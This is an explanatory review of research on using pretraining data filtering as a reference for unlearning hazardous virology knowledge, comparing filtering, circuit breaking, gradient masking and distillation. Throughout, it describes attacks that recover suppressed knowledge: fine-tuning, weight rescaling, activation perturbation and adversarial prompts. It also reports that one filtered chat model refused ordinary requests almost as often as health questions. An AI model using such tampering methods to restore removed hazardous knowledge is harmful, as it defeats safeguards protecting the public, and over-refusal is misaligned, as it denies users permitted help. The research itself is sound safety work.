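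The pretraining corpus has about 410 million documents, so 8.42% is roughly 34.5 million, or 1,400 times the number of papers in WMDP's forget set. The filtered models are therefore references for removing a whole subject, as the word list defines it, rather than only those papers.

Filtering takes little compute compared with training. The most compute-intensive version, with the classifier in both stages, added 0.83% to the training compute, and about half of that increase came from generating synthetic data. The weak filter added 0.61%. Most of the extra compute for a filtered reference goes to the second pretraining run. Each model took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 GPUs, and the compute contract for all the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000.

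### Keeping the amount of training equal

All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion of web text from DCLM (which Hubble also uses) and 50 billion in annealing. Because filtering leaves less text, the filtered models repeated a little of their data to reach the same total. For the weak filter's annealing data, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

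Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so less training cannot explain a lower score for the filtered model. However, some permitted documents appear more often in the filtered run than in the unfiltered one, so the models differ by slightly more than the removed text. This seems a reasonable choice, since a shorter run would have introduced a worse difference. The runs also share their main hyperparameters, as Yoon and colleagues recommend for a reference model.

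### Why the usual benchmark score misleads

On WMDP-Bio, the biology test in WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the answer options without the questions, the models still chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. A model can therefore score well above chance with little of the knowledge that the benchmark is meant to measure.

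They made two subsets to reduce this problem:

- The *robust* subset leaves out the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone. The other 868 remain in the usual multiple-choice format.
- The *cloze* subset has 1,076 questions and hides the options. The researchers compute the probability that the model gives to each of the four answers separately, correct it for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. They dropped 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above".

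The robust subset still includes questions that two of the three models could guess from the options. The cloze format is hard even for models that know a good deal of biology, so a cloze score near 25% is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, scores 72.4% on the full test, 64.6% on the robust subset and only 46.3% on the cloze subset.

The filter might also have removed many multiple-choice exams, leaving the filtered models unfamiliar with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after filtering them with the word list. Lack of practice with the format doesn't explain the gap between the two models, which stayed at almost ten points because both gained about two points on the robust subset.

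### The score of a model without the subject

These are the results before any attack, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | Robust | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Unlearning papers commonly treat 25% on WMDP, the score expected from random guessing, as the ideal. For these models, that is the wrong target in the multiple-choice format. The strong-filter model scores 39.9% on the full test, which is 15 points from chance but only 13 points from the unfiltered model's score. By this measure, a method that pushed the unfiltered model down to chance would leave it further from the strong-filter reference than it started. On the cloze questions, chance is about the right target.

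The filtered models' extra ten points or so on the robust subset could come from general biology knowledge, shortcuts that remain in the questions, or documents that the filter missed. Their near-chance cloze scores suggest that seeing the options matters a lot. The exact figures wouldn't carry over to Zephyr-7B, the usual test model for WMDP, because it had a different pretraining corpus, but they make it doubtful that a Zephyr pretrained without documents on the subject would score near 25%.

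The gap between the unfiltered model and the reference is small for testing unlearning methods. It is 7.6 points on the robust subset and 11.9 on the cloze subset with the strong filter, while Khan and colleagues required at least 15 in their experiments. With 868 questions, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points per model. The gap is small partly because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, to save compute for filtering experiments. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size with far more training, scores 67.3%. Researchers can use the Deep Ignorance models to identify a method that is far from the reference, but not to rank two fairly good ones.

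Filtering did not noticeably reduce general ability. The average score over MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading was 56.1% for the unfiltered model, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. Most of the weak filter's gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the weakly filtered model scored 54.1% and the unfiltered model 47.1%. Chance differences between training runs, perhaps along with the replacement documents, are a likelier cause of that gain than the removal of virology. There is only one model per filter setting, so the size of these chance differences is unknown.

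WMDP left open how much introductory virology a model should lose along with the dangerous material, and O'Brien and colleagues don't settle the question. They report MMLU scores separately for biology and for the other subjects, but leave virology out of both groups because it overlaps with WMDP-Bio. Anyone could measure the loss by running the MMLU virology questions on the released models.

### Circuit breaking before any tampering

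O'Brien and colleagues applied two versions of circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. The plain version trains LoRA adapters at six layers. The other adds *latent adversarial training* (LAT), which perturbs the model's activations during fine-tuning to bring out the unwanted answers while training the model to withhold them.

Both versions affected general ability about as little as filtering did. They scored slightly lower than the filtered models on the robust multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on cloze. Lower scores are better for a safeguard, so O'Brien and colleagues call the approaches competitive. But if the filtered models are the reference, circuit breaking overshoots on multiple choice, because it makes the model worse at these questions than a model that never trained on the subject.

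Results under attacks through the prompt were also mixed. Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when the prompt included 16 other questions with their answers, but filtering did better on average when the prompt included a string of characters that an algorithm had optimized to draw out correct answers. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model improved its resistance to the prompts with example answers.

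Nothing in these scores would tell a developer that the two kinds of model differ much inside.

### Fine-tuning the models on the removed subject

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned every model on WMDP's biology forget set. They attacked each model four times, twice by updating all the weights and twice with LoRA. Each attack used two passes over the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. None of the ten earlier studies in their comparison had gone beyond 3,000 steps.

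The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning best in both question formats, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold advantage over the best post-hoc safeguards. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, and one of these attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They think good data may be harder to get than compute, since WMDP's questions and papers cost over $200,000 to assemble.

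This experiment comes close to a proper relearning test, because the filtered model shows how fast a model that had never trained on the subject would improve.

Most relearning tests don't include a model pretrained on filtered data. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and testing on 255 others. None prevented relearning. But the attacks could run until accuracy passed 60%, and the original model had scored only 51% before unlearning, so a successful attack must also have taught the model something new. Llama 3 has no version pretrained on filtered data that could show how much of the learning was new.

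O'Brien and colleagues got a cleaner result when they repeated the fine-tuning on harmless text, the Wikipedia articles in WikiText. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change. Any useful facts about viruses that WikiText might contain cannot explain the difference, because the filtered models trained on the same articles. The circuit-broken model must therefore have contained the answers before the fine-tuning. Someone with no interest in biology could restore them by accident while fine-tuning the model on company documents.

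Circuit breaking did better than data filtering against one attack. O'Brien and colleagues perturbed the activations at five layers, choosing the changes that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but didn't work on the cloze questions. They suspect that the perturbation taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

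Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives some support to that suspicion. Hoping to improve on filtering, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers to include errors and mixed the results into the annealing data. In the multiple-choice format, this made the models slightly slower to learn from a fine-tuning attack. In other cases it often raised their WMDP-Bio scores, although false statements shouldn't teach correct answers. They think the biology-themed text may have helped the models exploit weaknesses in the questions. If so, part of any rise in a relearning test may not reflect recovered knowledge.

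### Reading about the subject

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions about a paper after reading its abstract, as a person who has never studied virology can. They had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from abstracts in the forget set, and asked each question both with the abstract in the prompt ("open-book") and without it ("closed-book").

The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Filtered models with circuit breaking added mostly failed it, even though they were given the answer. None of the defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned a model on the subject and then gave it the abstract.

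The open-book result counts against filtering as a safety measure, because a model that can search the web doesn't need to have memorized the dangerous facts. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker with the same search tool could also look them up directly. If the filtered model is used as the reference for unlearning, an unlearned model should also be able to read about the subject and answer questions, since a model pretrained without the subject can do so. Circuit breaking removes this ability. A developer may well want that, but it goes beyond undoing what the model learned from the removed documents.

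Filtering may also be a poor safeguard against behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks than the unfiltered one, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of the corpus, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. A model pretrained without toxic text would still be a correct reference for unlearning toxicity, but matching it might do very little for safety.

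### Unlearning research with the released models

O'Brien and colleagues say their work doesn't focus on machine unlearning, though they offer the models as a test-bed for it. EleutherAI, the research group that led the pretraining, lists 18 models in its model card, *deep ignorance unfiltered*, and gives unlearning as one of their uses. The suite includes copies saved throughout training. As a precaution, the researchers withheld the documents that the filter removed, so anyone testing an unlearning method has to reconstruct that forget set or make do with the WMDP papers.

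*Deep Ignorance* compares safeguards by their scores on the same tests, but it doesn't measure how close any model is to the filtered one. Two models that both score 35% may get different questions right, or give very different probabilities to the wrong answers, and comparing average scores would miss this. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and measured how far the result is from the filtered model in answers, probabilities or activations.

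The closest comparison is in *unlearn*, a code repository in which EleutherAI calls the filtered model its "gold-standard". EleutherAI tunes an unlearning method until it performs well, then runs it again without the part of the loss that protects other abilities. It then fine-tunes the resulting model on the forget texts and compares its scores at each step with the filtered model's. EleutherAI reports that the unlearned models still aren't resistant to tampering, even though a method might be expected to remove knowledge more thoroughly when it no longer has to preserve anything. The repository's description gives no figures, so it doesn't show how far short the unlearned models fall, and it covers only the speed of relearning.

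*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used filtering as the baseline to improve on. Combining filtering with active suppression during pretraining made medical knowledge slower to acquire than filtering alone did.

The most serious challenge to the fine-tuning results is *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). Rosati, Carbo and colleagues changed the weights of the released unfiltered and strong-filter models without changing the models' outputs. Each attention layer multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by a constant c and dividing the key weights by c leaves these products, and therefore the outputs, unchanged.

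However, this rescaling changes fine-tuning. A query weight that is c times larger has a gradient c times smaller, and converting the resulting step back to the original scale divides it by c again. Measured in the original weights, plain gradient descent therefore changes the queries c² times more slowly and the keys c² times faster. Depending on the choice of c, this can speed up learning or slow it down.

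Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps with three seeds. These are the average scores at the end:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on held-out questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Strong filter, original weights | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

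Rescaling closed the filtered model's gap on the training questions and more than half of the gap on the held-out ones. It also made the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one, even though it removed nothing from the unfiltered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original tamper-resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization".

That claim is too strong for this evidence. Six points of the held-out gap remained, and the comparison was between a filtered model rescaled for speed and an unfiltered model with its original weights. A fairer test would use each model's fastest scaling. The attack was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, and the comparison included no unlearned model.

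Still, the result is a problem for using relearning speed to measure a model's distance from a filtered reference. Unlearning methods change the weights, which could slow later learning without removing any knowledge, or happen to speed it up. Two relearning curves that match under one fine-tuning setup may differ under another. Rescaling doesn't explain the WikiText result, though, because no constant could give a model facts that are missing from both its weights and its new training text.

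## How do errors in the filter change what the reference shows?

A filter can miss documents on the subject and remove documents that have little to do with it. Missed documents leave some knowledge of the subject in the filtered model, so an unlearning method that leaves the same knowledge in place looks more thorough than it is. Wrongly removed documents weaken the filtered model in other subjects, so the damage that unlearning does there looks acceptable. Experiments with small models show that both effects can be large and two reasonable filters for the same subject can produce very different references.

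### A worked example of each error

In the earlier example of a corpus with 10,000 articles on a family of viruses, the original model answers 80% of questions about these viruses correctly, and a model pretrained without any of the articles answers 35%. Suppose a filter misses 1,500 of the articles, and a model trained on the filtered data scores 55%. An unlearning method then lowers the original model's score to 57%. Measured against the filtered model, the method has removed 23 of the 25 points it should, or 92%. Measured against the model trained without any of the articles, it has removed 23 of 45 points, or about half. The same filter would make a thorough method appear to remove too much, because an unlearned model that reached the correct 35% would score 20 points below the filtered model.

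Now suppose another filter finds all 10,000 articles but also removes 50,000 on ordinary cell biology. On general biology questions, the original model scores 70%, a model pretrained without only the virus articles scores 67%, and the filtered model scores 58%. An unlearned model that scores 59% looks slightly better than the filtered reference, although removing only the virus knowledge should have left it at 67%. An unlearned model that did score 67% would appear to have kept nine points of unwanted knowledge. Losing cell biology could also lower the filtered model's score on the virus questions, say from 35% to 30%, by making it worse at working out the answers. Wrongly removed documents can therefore hide damage from unlearning and make the unlearning look less complete than it is.

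*Recall* is the share of relevant documents that a filter flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged documents that are relevant. With a given classifier, designers can usually raise recall only by flagging more doubtful documents, which lowers precision. The word list that O'Brien and colleagues used had 98% recall and 44% precision. On a corpus with 100,000 relevant documents, a filter with those rates would miss 2,000 of them and remove about 125,000 irrelevant ones.

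### Filtering words instead of whole documents

A filter that keeps or removes whole documents can't avoid some errors, because one document can mix several subjects. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French after training on millions of English web pages, some of which contained a short French phrase (Radford, Wu et al., 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). A filter that removed every document written in French would have kept the pages containing those phrases.

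Alec Radford, who worked on GPT-2, and Neil Rathi recount this case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In their own experiments, they filtered individual tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford chose to remove medicine and keep the neighbouring subject of biology.

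Rathi and Radford had to define medicine before they could count any errors. They based their definition mostly on the topics in three medical question sets. It covers virology, human physiology and neurology, but not psychiatry, epidemiology or pregnancy. A team that counted epidemiology as medicine would have gotten a different reference even if its classifier made no mistakes.

They labelled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. They selected 600 medical features and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and used it to filter the whole corpus.

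The labels show that web pages often mix medical text with other subjects. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. A separate classifier for whole documents flagged 18% of the documents, and half of the tokens in those weren't medical. Filtering whole documents therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and leaves medical text in many of the documents it keeps.

Rathi and Radford compared three filters:

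- *Document filtering* drops every flagged document.
- *Loss masking* leaves medical tokens in the text but excludes them from the loss, so the model gets no training in predicting them.
- *Token removal* also replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model never processes them.

A reference model trained with loss masking may still form some internal representation of medicine, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, because it takes in medical text as context for the words that follow.

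One study trained models with 521 million parameters at a range of filtering thresholds, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Token filtering could match document filtering's loss on medical text while giving a lower loss on biology and wrongly removing less of the harmless text.

The effect of filtering is measured as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. All the filters had a larger effect on larger models.

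The 7,000 figure is rough. If training tokens grew in proportion to parameters, as is usual in such experiments, the largest model used only about 900 times the compute of the smallest, so the estimate depends on extending the unfiltered curve to models smaller than any in the comparison. Measuring by loss also favours the token filters somewhat, because they act directly on the prediction of medical tokens.

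For that reason, Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models on questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. In free answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models were correct about ten times less often than the unfiltered model (up to twenty times according to a caption). Document filtering had a milder effect.

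For example, when asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model answered that they eat food contaminated with the bacterium that causes it. The document-filtered model also answered that food was the source, but named salmonella and a toxin from fungi. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Either of the last two models could serve as "the model without medicine", but an unlearned model that gave a vague answer about bad food would match only the document-filtered one.

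### One unlearned model and three references

Rathi and Radford also applied RMU to the unfiltered models, with PubMed articles as the forget set and books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set. They then fine-tuned the RMU models and the filtered models on medical text until each predicted it as well as the unfiltered model. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached that level in the fewest steps.

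| Filter used for the reference | Tokens the 1.8-billion-parameter reference needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as many |
| Loss masking | 3 times as many |
| Token removal | 13 times as many |

Compared only with a document-filtered model, RMU might seem fairly close to a model pretrained without medicine, but the same RMU model would look like a clear failure if token removal were the reference. The references also differ from each other more than RMU differs from the nearest one, since the token-removal model needed almost nine times as many tokens as the document-filtered model.

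The 1.5 probably makes RMU look better than it is, because the document-filtered model had trained on the medical passages in the documents that the filter kept, and so had less left to learn. The 13 may also be inaccurate. The token classifier disagreed with the automatic labels on about 11% of tokens, so token removal also leaves in some medical text and removes some non-medical text.

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model's loss on medical text was about three times as high as the token-removal model's, but it fell steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning. Compared with the token-removal model, RMU had removed far too much by initial loss and far too little by relearning speed. Both RMU and filtering became easier to undo as models grew, but RMU did so at a faster rate.

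The choice of filter also affected later safety training. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned chat versions of the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The token-removal model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

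### How much a model learns from what the filter misses

To measure the effect of mistakes, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the results. If a classifier has accuracy a and the experimenter flips a share r of its labels, the error rate becomes

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

With an accuracy of a = 0.89, flipping 5% of the labels raises the filter's error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, though further increases mattered less and less. Two good filters can therefore produce quite different references even if their error rates differ by only a few percentage points.

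A developer can compensate for a mediocre classifier by lowering its threshold, so that it removes nearly all documents on the subject but also wrongly removes many others. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better with larger models, which could learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text. But the more aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

When filtering starts also matters. When Rathi and Radford began filtering only after 40% of training, it was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. A model filtered only in the later stages of pretraining would therefore be a poor reference, no matter how good the classifier was.

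Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran a cleaner test by choosing a subject with a clear boundary. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. Because the Spanish stories were translations they had produced, they knew the correct label for each story and could set exactly how many the filter missed. The filtered model's Spanish improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through.

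They compared filtering with their own method, selective gradient masking, which reserves a few of the model's neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as Spanish changes only those parts, while some of the English text trains the model with those parts switched off. Unlabelled text trains the whole model. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero. If the reserved parts have already specialized in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text tends to change them more than the rest of the model, so deleting them also removes much of what the model learned from the Spanish stories that the labels missed.

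Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by estimating how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the masked model. When 20% of the Spanish text lacked a label, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but only matched the loss of an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses.

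Gradient masking had a cost. In a run with 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the masked model's English was only about as good as that of the filtered model 80% of the way through its training. But its final Spanish loss was almost the same as with a perfect filter. When labels are poor, then, a model that trained on all the data can end up closer to the intended reference than a filtered model does. (Goel and colleagues found something similar for poisoned images, where one post-hoc method beat retraining from an incomplete list.)

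Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues ran a larger experiment with real hazardous subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Their method, GRAM, gives each subject its own small module, which the developer can later remove.

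Roland and colleagues call filtering the gold standard for removal when every document has a label, but it did clearly worse than their own method, GRAM, in a test where they removed the labels from half of the data. The filter treated unlabelled text as harmless, so it let through roughly 20 million tokens on each subject it was meant to remove, or about 0.12% of the training text. On those subjects, the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training, while the GRAM model did only as well as the unfiltered model had after 60%.

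The 85% doesn't all come from missed text, because a model can predict part of any scientific paper from general knowledge of English. In a separate experiment on children's stories with complete labels, a model filtered to remove stories about deadlines still reached 65% on that topic. The missing labels were also a simple kind of error, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss documents of a particular type, such as lecture transcripts or forum posts, and could leave a whole branch of the subject in the training data. Roland and colleagues list data-dependent errors as a question for future work.

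It is unclear whether missed documents matter more or less in large models. With complete labels, Roland and colleagues found that the relative effect of filtering grew with model size up to 5 billion parameters, in line with Rathi and Radford's results. But both groups compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and the larger filtered models still had more knowledge of the removed subjects in absolute terms. Shilov and colleagues cite work on data poisoning in which the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, a filter good enough for a small reference model would let too many documents through for a large one.

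### What the filter takes from neighbouring subjects

Shilov and colleagues also trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's classifier. Their weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because those articles often contain some biology.

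Each model's loss was converted into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that a model trained on unfiltered data would need only 5% of the compute to do equally well. A negative penalty means that the model did better than the one trained on unfiltered data.

| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
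| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The two filtered models are nearly the same on biology, the subject to be removed, so a study that tested only biology could use either as its reference. On neighbouring subjects they differ widely. An unlearned model with a 40% penalty on those subjects would seem to have a lot of needless damage when compared with the weakly filtered model, but far less damage than the strictly filtered one.

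If a model should know no biology at all, perhaps it should also lose the biology in medical articles, so the strict filter may not be wrong to remove them. Whether those articles belong to S-full, the complete set of documents on the subject, is a policy decision. Shilov and colleagues attribute the weak filter's 7% to the biology articles themselves, which help a model with related subjects, so some loss on those subjects is part of the correct result.

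Training all the models for the same number of steps distorts the last column, independently of classification errors. Filtering freed some of those steps for more articles about culture, geography and history, so the filtered models got better at these subjects. An unlearned model that had lost nothing in these subjects would therefore look worse than either reference. This could be mistaken for collateral damage.

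The choice between these two filters hardly affected the relearning test. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other articles, an RMU model matched the unfiltered model's biology loss within 50 steps. The weak-filter model took 325 steps and the strict-filter model 350. RMU therefore looked 6.5 or 7 times easier to undo, depending on the filter, a much narrower range than Rathi and Radford's 1.5 to 13. Two filters can give similar results on one measure and very different results on another, so a study needs to compare them on the measure it reports.

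### When a better classifier makes a worse filter

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, identified documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained pairs of models, one with those documents and one without, on the same number of examples. At the chosen filtering threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in the harmless abilities they tested.

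Random guessing scores 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, which leaves two thirds of the above-chance score. The remaining score could come from hazardous documents the filter missed, from ordinary science, or from shortcuts that let models guess WMDP answers without the hazardous knowledge. If it comes mostly from missed documents, an unlearning method could match this reference at 30.8% while leaving most of the hazardous knowledge in the model.

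They also compared three filters. All three used a small language model fine-tuned to recognize harmful text. One filter used this classifier alone, another added a list of dangerous names, and the third added a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model given written instructions. The larger model had been the most accurate classifier in their tests, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96, against 0.94 for the small one. Yet the filter that included it slightly raised WMDP scores instead of lowering them. If that filtered model were the reference, even the unfiltered model would score slightly below it and so seem to have forgotten a little too much.

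Chen and colleagues suspect that their test documents caused this. They had no labelled data, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless answers to exam questions, which differ from real web pages. Rathi and Radford tested their token classifiers on real web pages and did find that more accurate classifiers made better filters when each removed 20% of tokens. Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they contained the information the filter was meant to catch. This check can reveal wrongly removed documents, but finding the ones the filter missed would require reading samples of what it kept.

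## Is an unlearned model with the same outputs as the reference equivalent to it?

A model can give almost exactly the same outputs as a retrained one and still keep much of what unlearning was supposed to remove. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this using subjects that are easy to separate from other text, so filter errors hardly matter. They trained a model to copy a retrained reference until the two models' outputs barely differed. When they fine-tuned both on the removed subject, the copy learned it much faster than the reference.

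### Copying a retrained model's outputs

The experiment had a language version and an arithmetic version. In the language version, the goal was to remove Korean. The original model had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion of Korean. The retrained reference, which Lee and colleagues call an *oracle*, had the same architecture but was trained only on the English.

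In the arithmetic version, the models had 300 million parameters and the subject to remove was multiplication and division. The original model trained on all four operations mixed with English text. The oracle trained on the same share of addition and subtraction, with more English text replacing the multiplication and division. Both models trained for 1,000 steps.

Lee and colleagues then trained the original model to imitate the oracle, on the forget set as well as on permitted text. The training lowered the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities,

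KL = sum over all tokens of p_oracle · log(p_oracle ÷ p_copy),

which is zero only if both models give every token the same probability. The copy therefore learned to predict Korean as poorly as a model trained only on English. Practical unlearning methods can't do this, because it requires the reference model as a teacher. By the end, the divergence was close to zero, so even FADE, which compares whole distributions of answers, should find little difference between the copy and the oracle. As a control, Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the oracle.

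They then fine-tuned all three models on the forget set for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean and 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and, at each point in training, used the result from the rate that restored the most performance. The copy made from the original model relearned quickly, while the imitator that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The same pattern appeared at every learning rate.

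The language oracle trained on only half as many tokens as the original model, so it might have relearned slowly partly because it was less developed. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the imitator with random starting weights trained on both the English and the Korean text and still relearned as slowly as the oracle. The result was also similar in the arithmetic version, where the oracle and the original model had the same number of training steps. However, the copy had more training in total than the others, since it went through pretraining and then imitation. An oracle given extra steps on permitted text would have been a useful further control.

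The most likely explanation is that the copy's weights still contained most of what the original model had learned about Korean or multiplication, and that imitation taught the copy not to use it. Matching the retrained model's outputs is necessary for equivalence but not sufficient. In *Deep Ignorance*, the circuit-broken models also relearned much faster than the filtered ones, and Lee and colleagues' result suggests that a closer match in outputs wouldn't have prevented this.

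Relearning speed also has to be compared with a reference. In the comments on the researchers' LessWrong forum post, also titled *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of them mentions that even the arithmetic oracle reached 50% accuracy on multiplication and division under this attack. Without an oracle, researchers could easily have mistaken that 50% for recovered knowledge.

### Unlearning first, then distilling

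Training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher) is called *distillation*. Companies already use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. The imitator that started from random weights relearned slowly, which suggested a way to approximate a retrained model without having one as a teacher. The developer first suppresses the subject with an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the result into a new model with random weights. The student learns to do what the teacher does, and should mostly not acquire the abilities that the teacher no longer shows.

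Lee and colleagues tried this with GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every token equal probability on the forget set. Unlearning required labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it. The distilled students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some relearned nearly as slowly as the oracle. RMU gave the weakest result, in arithmetic. Its teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had dropped from 87.5% to 62%. The MaxEnt teacher did better on both, at 1.3% and 80%.

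Some of these students probably relearned about as fast as the oracle even though their outputs differed. GradDiff raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to above 30, far above the loss of about 12.5 that comes from giving every token equal probability. A model trained on English is unlikely to be that bad at Korean, so a student that copies GradDiff's predictions would match the oracle's outputs poorly. Like similar outputs, similar relearning speed therefore doesn't prove that two models are equivalent.

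In these experiments, distilling into random weights took about as much training as pretraining did. To save some of it, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged version of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise.

At α = 0 the weights are unchanged, and at α = β = 1 they are fully random. Distillation then continues until the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on permitted tasks or has gone through the pretraining data once. When the weights are damaged more, the student needs more training to recover, and relearning afterwards is slower.

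Robustness is scored on a scale where the unlearned model gets 0 and the oracle gets 1. Suppose that after the same attack, the unlearned model solves 90% of multiplication problems, the oracle 50% and the UNDO model 60%. The UNDO model has closed 30 points of the 40-point gap, so its robustness is 0.75. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle's robustness with 60–80% of the compute of retraining on perfectly filtered data.

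The real saving is probably smaller, because Lee and colleagues measure compute in training steps and each distillation step also runs the teacher. If the teacher is as large as the student, this adds roughly a third to the compute of an ordinary step, so 60–80% of the steps would take about 80–107% of the compute. UNDO would still save most of the labelling.

### Objections to distillation as a substitute

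A commenter on the LessWrong post had hoped for near-perfect robustness with 1% of the pretraining compute, and called the method "brutally expensive" because even half of the oracle's robustness takes about 30%. One of the researchers replied that the exact percentages matter less than the comparison between noise levels, and that AI companies may have faster ways to distil. Both were surprised that full distillation took as much compute as pretraining. The researcher suggested that the pretrained models may have had too little training, which would make the compute for distillation look high relative to pretraining.

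The same commenter doubted that distilling an unlearned model differs much from filtering. RMU roughly turns a model into one that produces noise when a text looks harmful and behaves normally otherwise. Distilling that model would then be like using a classifier to remove harmful text, and a classifier that needs less compute could do the same job. If this is right, a distilled model has the same kinds of errors as a filtered one, because the student still learns from every harmful text that the unlearned teacher fails to recognize.

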